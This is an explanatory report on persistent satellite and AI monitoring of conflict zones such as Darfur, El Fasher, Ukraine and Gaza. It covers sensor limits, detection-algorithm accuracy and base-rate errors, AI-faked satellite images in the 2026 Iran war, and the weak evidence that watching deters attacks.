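# Persistent AI monitoring of conflict zones and the risks to the people being watched

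## What does it mean to watch a conflict zone continuously, and who does it?

Persistent monitoring of a conflict zone means observing the same place often enough to follow events as they happen. Human rights groups, university laboratories, UN bodies, companies, armies and border agencies all do it, mostly with satellites but also with drones and fixed cameras. Some want to document or deter atrocities, while others want to route food convoys, pick targets or stop people at a border. The people watched are civilians who live in the area or are trying to leave it, and the watchers can seldom ask their permission.

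Rights groups that monitor a conflict zone "continuously" work from a series of still satellite images, not unbroken video. What they can learn depends largely on resolution, which is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and revisit rate, which is how often a sensor can image the same spot. The satellites that cover everything every day are too coarse to show a person, so seeing people requires sharper satellites that cover only the places somebody has paid for.

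### The sensors

Most of the pictures come from optical satellites, which carry telescopes with digital cameras and need daylight and a clear sky. Planet, an American company, has the widest coverage, with hundreds of small satellites that image the Earth's whole landmass every day in pixels 3 metres across. It also sells images in half-metre pixels from satellites that customers can point. According to NASA, the main group of these, called SkySat, can revisit a place up to ten times a day. Planet's competitor Vantor has ten satellites, the sharpest of them with 30-centimetre pixels, and advertises up to 15 revisits a day, with images reaching the ground as little as 15 minutes after collection. These revisit rates describe what a fleet can do when someone orders images, so they don't show how often anyone actually images a given village in Darfur.

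Optical satellites cannot photograph the ground through cloud or at night. Radar satellites can image it in both conditions because they send out microwave pulses and record the echoes. A small satellite cannot carry the long antenna needed for a sharp image, so processing combines echoes gathered along the satellite's path to imitate one, a technique called synthetic aperture radar. The Finnish company ICEYE has launched 82 such satellites, according to ESA's *About ICEYE*, with a mean revisit time of 20 hours at the equator. Here too, sharper images cover less area. The frame is 5 kilometres square in the sharp "spot" mode and 100 kilometres wide in the "scan" mode, where the resolution is coarser, at under 15 metres. ICEYE's current generation resolves 16 centimetres at best, and Jewett (2026), in *Iceye’s Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution*, reports a successor designed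 for 11. Reading a radar image takes training because it does not look like a photograph. Metal and hard corners appear bright, and smooth ground appears dark.

Heat sensors are by far the coarsest instruments, but they are among the most useful because armies and militias burn things. The VIIRS sensor flies on three American weather satellites and records infrared radiation in pixels 375 metres wide. NASA publishes the detections free, generally within three hours, and emails alerts to anyone who signs up for an area, as NASA's *Wildfires Can't Hide from Earth Observing Satellites* explains. NASA (2026) estimates that in good conditions VIIRS can detect a flaming fire of about 20 square metres by day and about 2 square metres by night. A thatched hut 4 metres across covers about 13 square metres, so VIIRS should detect one burning alone at midnight but probably not at noon. The fire could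 be anywhere in the pixel, so an alert cannot show which side of a road is burning. NASA's *FIRMS FAQ* also warns that superheated smoke can cause false detections at night.

Drones fly low enough to show faces and can circle one street for hours. Unlike satellites, they have to enter a country's airspace, where people on the ground can shoot them down. Fixed cameras on border towers or camp fences come closest to literally continuous watching, but only over a very small area.

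Dividing an object's dimensions by the width of ground each pixel covers gives the number of pixels it spans in a picture. The table assumes a body 1.7 metres long, a pickup truck of about 5.3 by 1.9 metres and a round hut 4 metres across.

| Pixel width | Where such images come from | Person lying down | Pickup truck | Hut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | Vantor, on order | 6 pixels by 2 | 18 by 6 | 13 across |
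| 50 cm | Planet's SkySat, on order | 3 by 1 | 11 by 4 | 8 across |
| 3 m | Planet, every day | a fraction of one pixel | 2 by less than 1 | about 1 |
| 30 m | free government satellites such as Landsat | nothing | nothing | nothing, though a burnt village may leave a dark patch |
| 375 m | VIIRS heat sensor | nothing | nothing | one warm pixel, if it is on fire |

Satellite images with half-metre resolution are sharp enough to show that people are present and to tell types of vehicle apart, according to an analyst at the imagery company DigitalGlobe in Apogeo Spatial's *Satellites Show Promise in Preventing Atrocities* (around 2013). Even at 30 centimetres, they can't distinguish a man from a woman or a fighter from a farmer, so careful analysts describe what they see cautiously. When the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, took the city of El Fasher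 in October 2025, the Humanitarian Research Lab at the Yale School of Public Health looked for objects of a certain length. It found a sudden spread of objects between 1.3 and 2 metres long, many with discoloured ground around them. Its later report described at least 150 "clusters of objects consistent with human remains", according to JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025). Videos that RSF soldiers filmed and posted supported that reading much more strongly than the satellite images alone could.

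Some things never appear in satellite images at any resolution. Sivacolundhu (2015) points out that damage to the side of a building from a tank or artillery can be invisible from above, as can weapons hidden inside a civilian house. Rape and detention leave no mark that a satellite can record.

### From an order to a reader

Tasking a satellite means ordering it to image a chosen place at a chosen time. The customer sends the company coordinates, a time frame and an interval, and the hard part is knowing which coordinates to send. During the ethnic violence in Kyrgyzstan in 2010, UNOSAT, the UN's satellite analysis office, had heard reports of burning houses. It checked coarse heat data, found fires in an urban area and only then ordered detailed images. Rumours, phone calls from residents and government leaks can also help customers decide where to look.

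*Remote sensing analysis for documenting human rights violations* (2025), a review of 48 articles by researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, argues that customers usually task satellites after a particularly terrible event has become known. The resulting archive covers famous incidents but is a poor record of a war as a whole.

The satellite then collects the image, if the weather allows. Around 2013, UNOSAT needed one to three days, sometimes longer, to get an image after requesting it, and could then produce a rough first product within six hours. Delivery from orbit has since become much faster.

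The next step is detection, in which an analyst or a program compares the new image with an older one and marks what changed. Comparing images by eye was still the leading method in the studies that the Erlangen review covers, which were published between 2006 and 2023. Expectations can easily influence what people see. The Engine Room's *Satellite Imagery for Human Rights Monitoring*, a guide for rights groups, gives the example of an investigator who is looking for body bags and mistakes a black car in a field for a pile of them.

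Analysts therefore need to combine images with other sources. The Yale lab studied farming villages around El Fasher using three kinds of satellite data, and allAfrica's *Sudan* reports that it concluded with "high confidence" that the RSF had burned at least 41 communities in ten weeks of 2024. NASA's heat detections gave the dates and approximate locations of the fires. Vegetation indices, which measure how green the ground is from the light it reflects, showed what had happened to the land. Sharp images showed the buildings. None of this identifies who lit the fires, which has to come from witnesses, videos and knowledge of who controlled the area. Evidence from the place itself, which analysts use to check their reading of an image, is called ground truth, and it is scarce in wars. Radio Dabanga's *North Darfur* quotes the lab acknowledging "significant limitations" in the method, because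 less data is available from Sudan than from other places and the people who do report from there are probably not a representative sample.

The Erlangen review found a worrying shift in how researchers use satellites. Until about 2013, they mostly used them to check claims from people on the ground. From 2014 on, they more often started with satellite data and checked it against other remote data, without drawing on local knowledge at either step.

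Once there is a finding, someone has to decide what to disclose, to whom, when and in how much detail. The Yale lab normally publishes detailed images. In November 2026 it reported that Sudan's army had bombarded vehicles and buildings in the town of El Nahud, some of them in residential areas, but withheld the locations and pictures of the damage because it feared for the civilians there, according to Radio Dabanga's *Sudan war* (2026).

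Findings reach readers through private briefings as well as public reports. In *Written Testimony* to a British parliamentary committee, the lab's director, Raymond (2026), counts nearly 70 public reports during the siege of El Fasher, about one every nine days, and more than two dozen private briefings to British officials since July 2023. The lab can't control who reads a public report, and the states and armed groups fighting in the conflict can download it as easily as diplomats can.

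### The watchers

Human rights groups mostly investigate after an allegation has been made. Amnesty International used images from before and after an attack on two Nigerian villages to count 3,700 destroyed structures and support witnesses' accounts. University laboratories have more technical skill and can follow one place for years if someone funds them. The Yale lab began its Sudan work in May 2023 under a US State Department programme. It gave up that money in January 2024 to issue warnings independently, and has since relied on private donors.

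UNOSAT works only on request, usually from other UN agencies that need anything from flood maps to damage assessments. It has also agreed to supply analysis to the International Criminal Court. Militaries watch conflict zones to help them fight, and their satellites and drones are generally better than any a charity can rent. Border agencies such as the European Union's Frontex fly aircraft and drones over migration routes to detect crossings early.

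Nearly all of this monitoring depends on satellite companies whose customers have opposed interests. Six of Vantor's ten satellites fall under a licence for use across US government agencies, according to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*. ICEYE's launches in 2026 carried satellites for its commercial fleet as well as for the Polish Armed Forces, the Portuguese Air Force and, in July, one for the Finnish Defence Forces. A rights group that buys a picture of a shelled market may be using the same satellite as an army's planners. That does not make the picture wrong, but the group is only a small customer of the company that supplies it.

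At least one nonprofit, Common Space, wants to be independent of the commercial market and plans a satellite constellation for humanitarian use. Wall (2026), in *Nonprofit Common Space will launch 1st 'humanitarian satellite' in 2027*, reports that the nonprofit has hired the company Satellogic to build and operate the first satellite. Satellogic also sells images through Vantor, so Common Space will be only partly independent of that market.

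Some conflicts get more attention than others, regardless of who funds the work. The studies in the Erlangen review examined Ukraine most often, followed by Sudan, Myanmar, Syria and Nigeria. The review found no studies of Mali, Burkina Faso or Yemen, although many people have died there and satellites pass over those countries as often as they pass over Ukraine.

### How the practice began

In August 1995 Madeleine Albright, then US ambassador to the UN, showed the Security Council classified images as evidence of the mass killings at Srebrenica, in Bosnia, the month before. An international tribunal had already indicted the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić in July, which weakens Sivacolundhu's claim that the images changed the narrative of the war and brought both men before the tribunal. The US government alone owned the satellites, selected the images and decided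 when to release them, and it showed them to the world only after the killing was over.

That monopoly weakened after 1999, when the first commercial high-resolution satellite was launched and anyone with enough money could buy images. Rights groups used these images to map burned villages in Darfur, and the Satellite Sentinel Project later tried to deter attacks in Sudan by announcing that it was watching. According to Apogeo Spatial, about a dozen governmental and commercial imaging satellites were in orbit around 2013. Planet alone now operates hundreds. A researcher who hears of an attack today can usually find an image of the place from that week, though it may not be sharp enough to confirm what happened.

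### What can go wrong for the people watched

Monitoring can go wrong in four ways that are easily confused. The first is failed protection, when the watchers see an attack coming and warn everyone they can reach, but the attack happens anyway, as it did at El Fasher. The second is exploitation by belligerents. The Engine Room warns that publishing the coordinates of a camp for displaced civilians could guide attackers to it. The third is reuse of data, or function creep, which can cause harm without an attacker. An aid agency might count tents to plan water deliveries, and a border force might later use the same count to forecast arrivals. The fourth is loss of control over the results, when a company declines to sell an image, a government restricts it or a funder withdraws, and the watchers can no longer decide what happens to their work.

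Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. The Yale lab withheld the locations in El Nahud, which made its report less useful to anyone planning the next strike. But this also gave aid workers less to act on and left outside analysts unable to check the finding.

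## How does software turn images into claims about people, and how often is it wrong?

Software can measure that a place looks different from before in a satellite image, but it can't recognise an attack. People infer a fire from that difference, an attack from the fire, and what happened to the residents from the attack. Researchers usually test only the start of this chain, so a published accuracy of 84% may be weak evidence that the final claim is true.

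That figure comes from *Employing Moderate Resolution Sensors in Human Rights and International Humanitarian Law Monitoring* (Marx 2013), a doctoral dissertation about Darfur, the region of western Sudan where government-backed militias and later the army destroyed thousands of villages from 2003 on. The method is simple enough to follow step by step, and Marx published its failures as well as its successes.

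### Comparing a village with its own past

Marx used free images from Landsat 7, an American satellite that passes over the same spot every 16 days. Its 30-metre pixels are too coarse to show individual huts, but a village that burns changes colour as a whole. Huts in the area were mostly dead wood and straw, which reflect a lot of near-infrared light, just beyond what the eye can see. Char and ash reflect much less.

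The first step was to outline each village by hand, using sharper pictures from Google Earth. A program then averaged the near-infrared reflectance of the darkest fifth of the pixels inside the outline, for each of 17 clear images from October 2000 to December 2003. Those 17 readings are the village's baseline. Each village is compared with its own baseline, so a village on dark soil doesn't look burnt merely because its neighbours are brighter. Marx left out the rainy months, when new grass changes the readings.

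In 2004 the program took a new reading from each usable image, 11 in all, and ran a t-test on it:

t = (m − x) / (s / √n)

Here m is the baseline average, x is the new reading, s is the standard deviation of the baseline readings (how much they scatter) and n is the number of baseline readings. A large t means the village has darkened by much more than its brightness normally varies. The program flagged a village as possibly destroyed when a drop that large should occur by chance less than once in 10,000 readings.

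Marx checked the flags against a list from the US State Department's Humanitarian Information Unit, which records the condition of villages in Darfur each year. The program flagged 76 of the 92 villages listed as destroyed in 2004 and missed 16. It also flagged 12 of the 87 villages listed as never damaged. Overall, it was right about 151 of 179 villages, or 84.4%.

At the formula's false alarm rate of one in 10,000, 87 villages with 11 readings each should have produced about 0.1 false alarms, but there were 12. The formula treats each new reading as exact, although it varies just as the baseline readings do. It also doesn't account for ordinary changes in and around a village. Marx suspected that some residents had burned fields beside their village or lost a few fences. False alarms were most common in the smallest villages, occurring at 7 of the 26 that covered fewer than 50 pixels.

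Some of the misses came from missing images or mistakes in the ground truth rather than from the program. Clouds left a gap in the images from early June to mid-November 2004. Sharper images later showed that one village recorded as destroyed was still standing, and that three others had apparently burned in late 2003.

Marx then ran a modified version of the program across all of Darfur for 2002 to 2008, using 2,666 villages from the list of destroyed ones. It flagged 1,757 of them, or 66%. The attackers' methods made the biggest difference. West of Kutum, in North Darfur, witnesses described raiders who wrecked and looted villages without burning them, and the program flagged only 104 of 324. Near Donkey Dereisa, in South Darfur, the attackers used fire, and it flagged 220 of 240. A map based only on these flags would understate the destruction west of Kutum.

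Every village in this larger test was already on the list of destroyed ones. Because the test included no intact villages, it can't measure how often the method raises false alarms, and a mistaken flag could only show up as a wrong date. The program's dates look unreliable. Marx found just 16 villages with a dated eyewitness account, and the program's dates fitted eight of them, conflicted with five and were missing for three. Some of the five conflicts may not be program errors, because witnesses can be unsure of dates and many villages were attacked several times.

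These flags also supported a political claim. During a ceasefire from September to early December 2003, the government and the rebels accused each other of breaking the truce. All the villages whose destruction the program dated to the ceasefire lay in one area, where a rebel group that had not signed it was active. The dissertation suggests that these attacks may not have been violations. *A New Approach to Detecting Mass Human Rights Violations Using Satellite Imagery* (Marx, 2013), a short paper for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, goes further and concludes that the results "do not corroborate" the accusations. That conclusion is too strong because the method missed a third of all destroyed villages and two thirds of those near Kutum, and 2003 was a poor year for images. A lack of flags elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that nobody broke the truce there.

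### Detectors that learn from examples

Marx picked near-infrared light because burnt straw looks dark in it. Most newer detectors learn which signals to use from examples. People label thousands of buildings as damaged or intact, and the program adjusts until its output matches the labels.

*An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* (Dietrich, Peters and colleagues, 2024) describes a program trained to detect damage in free radar images from the European satellite mission Sentinel-1, using damage labels from UNOSAT. The program gives each 10-metre square a probability of damage, and the user sets the cut-off with a slider. At a cut-off of 0.5, the program found 85% of the damaged spots in the test, and 67% of its alerts were correct. At 0.655, 90% of its alerts were correct, but it found only 47% of the damage. A user might choose the higher cut-off to estimate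 regional totals and the lower one to look for damage that others have missed.

At the strict setting, the tool estimated that more than 400,000 buildings in Ukraine, about 2.7% of the total, were probably damaged in the first two years of the war. In the test, that setting wrongly flagged 2.7% of undamaged spots. If this rate held for every intact building in Ukraine, false alarms alone would produce about as many flags as the tool raised in total. The rate clearly doesn't hold everywhere, because the flags cluster where the fighting was worst. The test also scored single spots instead of whole buildings. But the 90% figure comes from a test with a far higher share of damaged places than Ukraine as a whole, so it can't be applied to the 400,000 buildings.

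Dietrich and colleagues tested their tool only in Ukraine. They expected it to adapt well to other places given enough local data, and they meant it to complement human checks. Two later studies measured how well a detector works in a new place without that help.

*BRIGHT* (2025) is a collection of images from 14 events, mostly natural disasters but also the war in Ukraine. It pairs an ordinary photograph from before each event with a radar image from afterwards. The usual score is overlap, the area that both the program and the human labellers marked divided by the area that either marked. In the standard test, researchers train a program on some images from every event and test it on other images from the same events. In the harder test, they train it on 13 events and test it on the remaining one, repeating this for each event in turn.

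*Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026) describes the 2026 BRIGHT Challenge, a public contest in which teams had to find each building and grade its damage. Entries were scored from 0 to 1. Teams developed their programs on familiar events, then applied them to two new ones.

| Test | Score on familiar events | Score on unseen events |
|---|---|---|
| *BRIGHT*, one leading program, average of 14 events | 51.4% | 39.4% |
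| The same program, war in Ukraine only | 47.4% | 35.8% |
| 2026 challenge, best team on each set | 0.513 | 0.182 |
| 2026 challenge, the team that led on familiar events | 0.513 | 0.069 |
| 2026 challenge, the organisers' baseline program | 0.184 | 0.021 |

Even the overlap percentages overstate how well the programs assess buildings, because they average in the empty ground between buildings, which is easy to identify. Across all the familiar images combined, the program in the table's first row scored 97% on empty ground and 40% on partially damaged buildings.

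The size of the fall also varied a lot. On the 2021 eruption at Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the same program's score fell only from 62.9% to 60.4%, perhaps because lava is easy to see. On the 2023 hurricane at Acapulco, in Mexico, it fell from 47.0% to 28.5%. In the challenge, the ranking on familiar events was a poor guide to the ranking on new ones. An aid agency that chose the team with the best development score would have got a program that did less than half as well as the winner in the new places.

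*BRIGHT* gives two reasons for the falls. Wreckage looks different on radar from one event to the next, possibly because of building materials, street layout or the satellite's angle. Developers also have no labelled images from the new place, so they can't tell which version of their program works best there. Adding one labelled pair for training and another for choosing the version raised the average from 39.4% to 43.2%, but the figure for Ukraine rose only from 35.8% to 37.0%. In a war, someone also has to make those labels while the attacks continue.

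War damage is hard to detect even when the software is used in the region where it was trained. *Changes in Gaza* (2025), which trained a detector on image pairs from 2023 and 2024, describes damage that typically covers small areas with blurred edges, among buildings of similar style. *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2025) uses a network that learns without labelled examples. The network reduces Planet's satellite images to compact descriptions, and the software looks for places where the description changes between dates. It did better than older methods that compare pixels, though the evidence comes from a few cases, all in Sudan.

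All these scores measure agreement with labels. Experts made the labels for *BRIGHT* mostly by looking at satellite images, with some field visits. If the experts and the program both miss a shell hole in a side wall, the program's answer still counts as correct.

General-purpose AI models that describe images in words make another kind of error. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, a November 2026 paper, found that these models report damage that isn't there when they are given the name of a place. An analyst who asks about a town will normally name it, and the error would seem especially likely for a place known for its war.

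### From shelters to people

To estimate how many people are in a camp, aid agencies can use software to outline the shelters, then multiply the number of shelters by an average number of people in each.

*Semi-supervised Shelter Mapping for WASH Accessibility Assessment in Rohingya Refugee Camps* (2025) shows how software outlines shelters (WASH stands for water, sanitation and hygiene). Violence in Myanmar in 2017 drove more than a million people into Bangladesh, where they live in 33 camps covering 24 square kilometres, or about 24 square metres per person, including paths and latrines. The researchers adapted the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in images. They trained it on shelter outlines hand-drawn by UNOSAT and the humanitarian mapping group REACH, and on unlabelled drone and satellite images from 2017 to 2025. Roofs are harder to tell apart in these camps, which grew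 wherever there was room, than in camps planned by the UN, which tend to have orderly plots.

Suppose the software counts 10,000 roofs in a hypothetical camp, and planners assume five people live under each and order food for 50,000. If 1,000 of the roofs cover shops, latrines or empty shelters, and the others house four people on average, the camp holds 36,000. The estimate is 39% too high even though the software outlined every roof correctly. Better software won't fix this, because the number of people per shelter has to come from a household survey or a registration list, and it goes out of date whenever families arrive, leave or split up.

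The Rohingya study also tracks living space per person, which requires a headcount from another source. If planners got that headcount by multiplying the number of shelters by five, dividing total floor space by it would only give a fifth of the average shelter's floor space. Estimates of the number of dead at El Fasher similarly rely on inferring people from objects on the ground.

### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

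In an invented example, armed groups attack 20 of a region's 10,000 villages in a week. A detector flags 90% of the attacked villages (its sensitivity) and 1% of the others (its false positive rate). These rates are more favorable than any result in Marx's test.

The detector flags 18 of the 20 attacked villages and about 100 (1%) of the 9,980 quiet ones. Only 18 of its roughly 118 alerts are correct, a precision of about 15%. Without review, the system would report attacks on about 100 quiet villages every week.

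In Marx's 2004 test, 76 of 88 flags were correct, or 86%, even though that program had a much higher false positive rate. The share was this high because about half of the villages tested were already listed as destroyed. The share of correct flags depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector, so an aid agency can learn almost nothing from this test about how reliable flags would be in a week when one village in 500 burns.

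Another check, with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, is then run only on the flagged villages. It confirms about 16 of the 18 real attacks and lets through 5 of the 100 false ones, which raises precision to about 76%. By then, however, the process has missed nearly four of the 20 attacked villages.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. Before any alert, the odds that a given village has been attacked are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. Each positive result multiplies the odds by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 90 for the detector and 18 for the extra check. The odds after both are 90 × 18 / 499, or about 3.2 to 1, which is the same 76%.

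Multiplying like this is only valid if the two checks are independent, meaning that whatever causes the detector's error doesn't make the other check more likely to be wrong too. Checks are rarely independent in real monitoring. Suppose that farmers burning their fields cause half of the 100 false alerts, and that the extra check is a heat sensor. The sensor will confirm all 50 of those alerts because the fires are real, and it will also let through two or three of the others. Precision is then about 24%, not the 76% calculated above.

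Checks can share a mistake in other ways too. A bushfire that spread to the huts could show up in all three kinds of satellite data that the Yale lab combined around El Fasher. An analyst who opens a sharp image because of an alert already expects to see damage. Two programs trained on the same UNOSAT labels will tend to make the same errors, and two news reports may rely on a single phone call. A resident's account of what happened is valuable because errors in witness accounts have different causes than errors in satellite data. The Erlangen review found researchers relying less on this kind of ground truth.

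### What "consistent with" means

Analysts know most of this, and their wording reflects it. Marx's shorter paper describes a search for destruction "consistent with mass human rights violations", and the Yale lab wrote of objects "consistent with human remains". Strictly, the phrase "consistent with" means that the image might well look like this if the claim were true. The strength of the evidence depends on comparing that with how often the image would look like this if the claim were false, which the phrase leaves out. A dark patch where a village stood is consistent with both arson and an accident. Arson may be likely because of something outside the image, such as 40 other villages burning in the same ten weeks along a road that one armed group controls.

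A careful reader will notice the gap. A newspaper headline usually closes it.

The term "high confidence" is no more precise. In Marx's dissertation, it means a drop that chance should produce in fewer than one in 200 readings, and 1,106 of the Darfur villages met that threshold. Another 651 met only a "medium" threshold of one in 20, which an unchanged village might well cross by chance because Marx had dozens of images of each place. The shorter paper describes all 1,757 villages as "high confidence". The Yale lab used the term for a judgement based on several kinds of data, and a diplomat who reads both has no way of knowing that the meanings differ.

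Somebody also has to decide how to label doubtful cases, and the finished data may not show that decision. When UNOSAT or another agency had marked a building "possibly damaged", *BRIGHT* relabelled it "intact" unless clear structural damage was visible. That is reasonable if the aim is to be sure about every building labelled as damaged. But a program trained on those labels will learn to pass over doubtful buildings, which a rescue team would want flagged.

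Images can't settle some questions. A burned village shows the same drop in near-infrared light whether its residents were inside or had fled the night before. People tend to fill such gaps with what they expect to see. *Remote sensing analysis for documenting human rights violations*, the Erlangen review, describes how Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, showed the Security Council aerial pictures in 2003 as evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, though it turned out to have none. The review cites the scholar Andrew Herscher, who argues that the US administration saw in the pictures what it most feared. Only a handful of the 51 studies in the review discussed how the researchers' own position might have affected their reading of the images.

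### Faked images, and real ones that people disbelieve

All of this assumes that the image is genuine, but many images weren't during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026.

The best-known fake came from the *Tehran Times*, a state-aligned English-language newspaper. It posted "before" and "after" satellite pictures of an American radar in Qatar that an Iranian drone had supposedly destroyed. DW's *Fact check* (2026) reports that the "before" picture was a February 2025 Google Earth image of a US naval base in Bahrain. The "after" picture had the same vehicles parked in the same places, but some of the buildings had changed shape. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that Google's detection tool found a hidden watermark in the "after" picture, which showed that Google's AI had generated all or part of it. DW counted more than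 950,000 views of the post.

The picture was fake and its caption named the wrong country, but Iran really had hit the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images showed the damage. Someone who concluded that the base was unharmed would also have been wrong. Exposing a fake removes a piece of evidence, but it doesn't show that the event never happened.

Other fakes exploited the credibility of professional satellite image analysts. An account on X posed as the Chinese imagery company MizarVision, which posts only on Chinese platforms, and published a picture of burning oil tanks in Qatar. The layout of the tanks was real, but the smoke plumes were near-copies of one another. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, a report by Chopra for the news agency AFP, describes another fake with meaningless coordinates printed on it. Future fakes may not contain such obvious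 mistakes.

Removing damage from an image may be harder to detect than adding it. *Not Only Missiles and Aircraft* (Wolman, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, reports that Iran used AI to erase real bomb damage from commercial images of its air bases and of oil refineries near Abadan. The source of this claim is unclear, so it deserves some caution. Citing the magazine *Wired*, Wolman also reports that the United States and Israel set out inflatable aircraft and camouflage nets before the first strikes to mislead Iranian analysts. A test for AI-generated images would not help there, because the satellite images were authentic.

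The most reliable way to expose a fake is to get another image of the same place from a source that the forger doesn't control. When pictures appeared online of the passenger terminal at Niamey airport in Niger on fire, Vantor's own satellite images helped to show that they were fake. But most people can't order a satellite image, and during the Iran war many companies limited public access to their sharpest pictures so that armed forces couldn't use them for targeting. DW argues that fakes took their place. Software for detecting AI images is a weak substitute. One tool rated a fake picture of burning oil fields in Qatar as probably AI-made, with 73% confidence, and DW warns that these tools also flag genuine images. As with the village detector, if most of the pictures that people check are real, a modest false positive rate will discredit a lot of genuine evidence.

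Mistaking real photographs for AI-generated ones can hurt the people in them. On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Iran's foreign minister posted a genuine photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, point out that the victims were left to prove that their deaths and grief were real. They also describe Saeed Ismail, a displaced young man in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Strangers decided that he was an AI creation because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled, and he spent hours trying to convince them that he existed.

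## Does being watched protect civilians from attack?

There is little evidence that satellite monitoring protects civilians, and in the two best-documented attempts the attack happened anyway. Analysts forecast the Sudanese army's 2011 seizure of Abyei, a disputed region on the border with what is now South Sudan, and the RSF's 2025 capture of El Fasher, and they published their warnings while the attackers were still preparing. These cases don't prove that monitoring never works, because satellite images can't show an attack that a commander called off. Monitoring seems to have helped mostly when people received a warning and fled, or when a government was acting slowly and cared what other governments thought.

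### Why exposure might stop an attack

One theory is that monitoring deters attackers, because a commander who expects the world to see a burned village may decide not to burn it. Amnesty International relied on this idea when it launched Eyes on Darfur in 2007 and invited the public to watch 12 threatened villages online. Amnesty International UK's *Amnesty International adopts powerful technology in campaign to protect people in Darfur* presented the website as a way to put Sudan's government on notice. Three years later, the actor George Clooney co-founded the Satellite Sentinel Project, which he called "the anti-genocide paparazzi".

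The other theory is that pictures of an atrocity, or of tanks gathering for one, should make it harder for foreign governments to do nothing, and those governments might then send peacekeepers or threaten sanctions. The Enough Project, the American campaign group that helped to run Satellite Sentinel, hoped that better and faster images would lead to "stronger, faster responses", but it treated whether this would work as an open question.

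Patrick Meier, who wrote the crisis-mapping blog iRevolutions, doubted the first theory before Satellite Sentinel had published any reports. His post *Will Using ‘Live’ Satellite Imagery to Prevent War in the Sudan* (2010) starts from the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard in a central tower can see every cell. The inmates never know whether the guard is looking, so they behave as if he always is. But prisoners can see the tower and know the guard can punish them, while a militiaman in Abyei can't see a satellite, may never have heard of the project and has little reason to expect punishment.

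The objection is easier to weigh as a formula. An attacker who calculates will go ahead if

G > p × q × C

where G is what he gains from the attack, p is the chance that outsiders detect it and work out who did it, q is the chance that someone then punishes him, and C is what the punishment would cost him. Satellites raise p. Suppose that they raise it from 30% to 90%, which would be a remarkable achievement. If q is 1%, the attacker's overall chance of punishment rises from 0.3% to 0.9%, and he will hardly notice. If q is 50%, it rises from 15% to 45%. So the same satellites might deter an army that fears a court or an air strike and do nothing to one that fears neither. The second theory is in effect a hope that the pictures will raise q as well.

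Meier also worried about speed. The project expected to need 8 to 24 hours to turn an image into a report, and men on a truck can raid a village or two in less time. He concluded that the project might do more to hold Western governments to account than to deter anyone in Sudan.

### Twelve villages in Darfur

According to WBFO's *Sudan's At-Risk Villages Get Help from Satellites* (2007), Amnesty and its partners chose the 12 villages because they were close to water or other important resources, had been threatened by the government-backed Janjaweed militias, or were near earlier attacks. They planned to post new images of the villages within days of each other, which is much less than the "around the clock" watching described in the launch statement.

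Amnesty made strong early claims for the project. According to Meier's post, it said that the watched villages had escaped attack while their neighbours had not, and that Omar al-Bashir's government had made notable changes in its decisions since the site went live. Amnesty also reported that Chad had cited the project as one of its reasons for accepting UN peacekeepers along its border.

Amnesty International USA's own advocacy director for sub-Saharan Africa corrected most of this in the comments under the post. The director wrote that Chad had changed its mind because tens of thousands of people wrote letters, sent emails and made calls. The website had given them a place to do this, but the director credited "the power of grassroots—not satellites". Attackers had struck three of the 12 villages, though one of those attacks seemed to have come from within the community. The director wrote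 that nobody would take this count as a sign that the project had deterred anyone.

A year earlier, Amnesty International USA's *Darfur* (2009) had given a worse count, reporting that Janjaweed militias and government forces had attacked four of the villages between January 2008 and March 2009 and destroyed many of their buildings. Neither account explains the difference. Amnesty International USA's *Satellite Evidence* describes later destruction in Negeha, an area of South Darfur that the project had marked as at risk. After reports that attackers had burned villages there in December 2010 and driven out more than 7,000 people, analysts compared images and found 554 structures damaged or destroyed since January 2010.

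There is also no sign that the Sudanese government, the intended audience, was paying attention. Sensors and Systems reported that the government had not responded specifically to the website or its images and continued to describe the abuses as an invention of a Western conspiracy.

The fact that four of the 12 villages were attacked doesn't show whether they were safer than they would have been without a satellite overhead. If monitoring had no effect and half of similar unmonitored villages were attacked in the same period, four or fewer of the 12 would be attacked about 19% of the time by chance. If only a fifth of similar villages were attacked, four or more of the 12 would be attacked about 21% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a project that protected people, had no effect or made things worse. The evidence is weaker still because attacks in Darfur came in campaigns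 that hit several villages at once, so the 12 villages are not independent trials.

Amnesty's choice of villages also makes a simple comparison misleading. The villages were in more danger than most from the start, so comparing them with the average village in Darfur would make the project look bad even if it had helped. Comparing them with neighbouring villages that attackers had already burned would make it look good, because those neighbours would be included only because they had been attacked.

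ACLS's *Monitoring Conflict to Deter Violence* (2015) is the abstract for a fellowship that helped the political scientist Grant Gordon complete a dissertation. Gordon planned to study whether the satellite project in Darfur reduced violence, global trends in how monitoring affects armed groups, and how it affects the decisions of individual soldiers in the Congolese army. The abstract gives no estimate of any effect, so it isn't evidence for or against the project.

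A convincing study would have to find villages that faced the same danger as the 12 and compare how attacks changed in both groups after June 2007. Even this comparison could mislead. If the attackers moved on to the next village, the watched villages would look safer only because the comparison villages had become more dangerous. Amnesty also had fresh images of the 12 villages and far fewer of other places, so it was more likely to notice damage in the 12, which would make the project look harmful. A joint African Union and UN force took over peacekeeping in Darfur at the end of 2007, six months after the website opened, and any effect it had would be hard to separate from the effect of the satellites.

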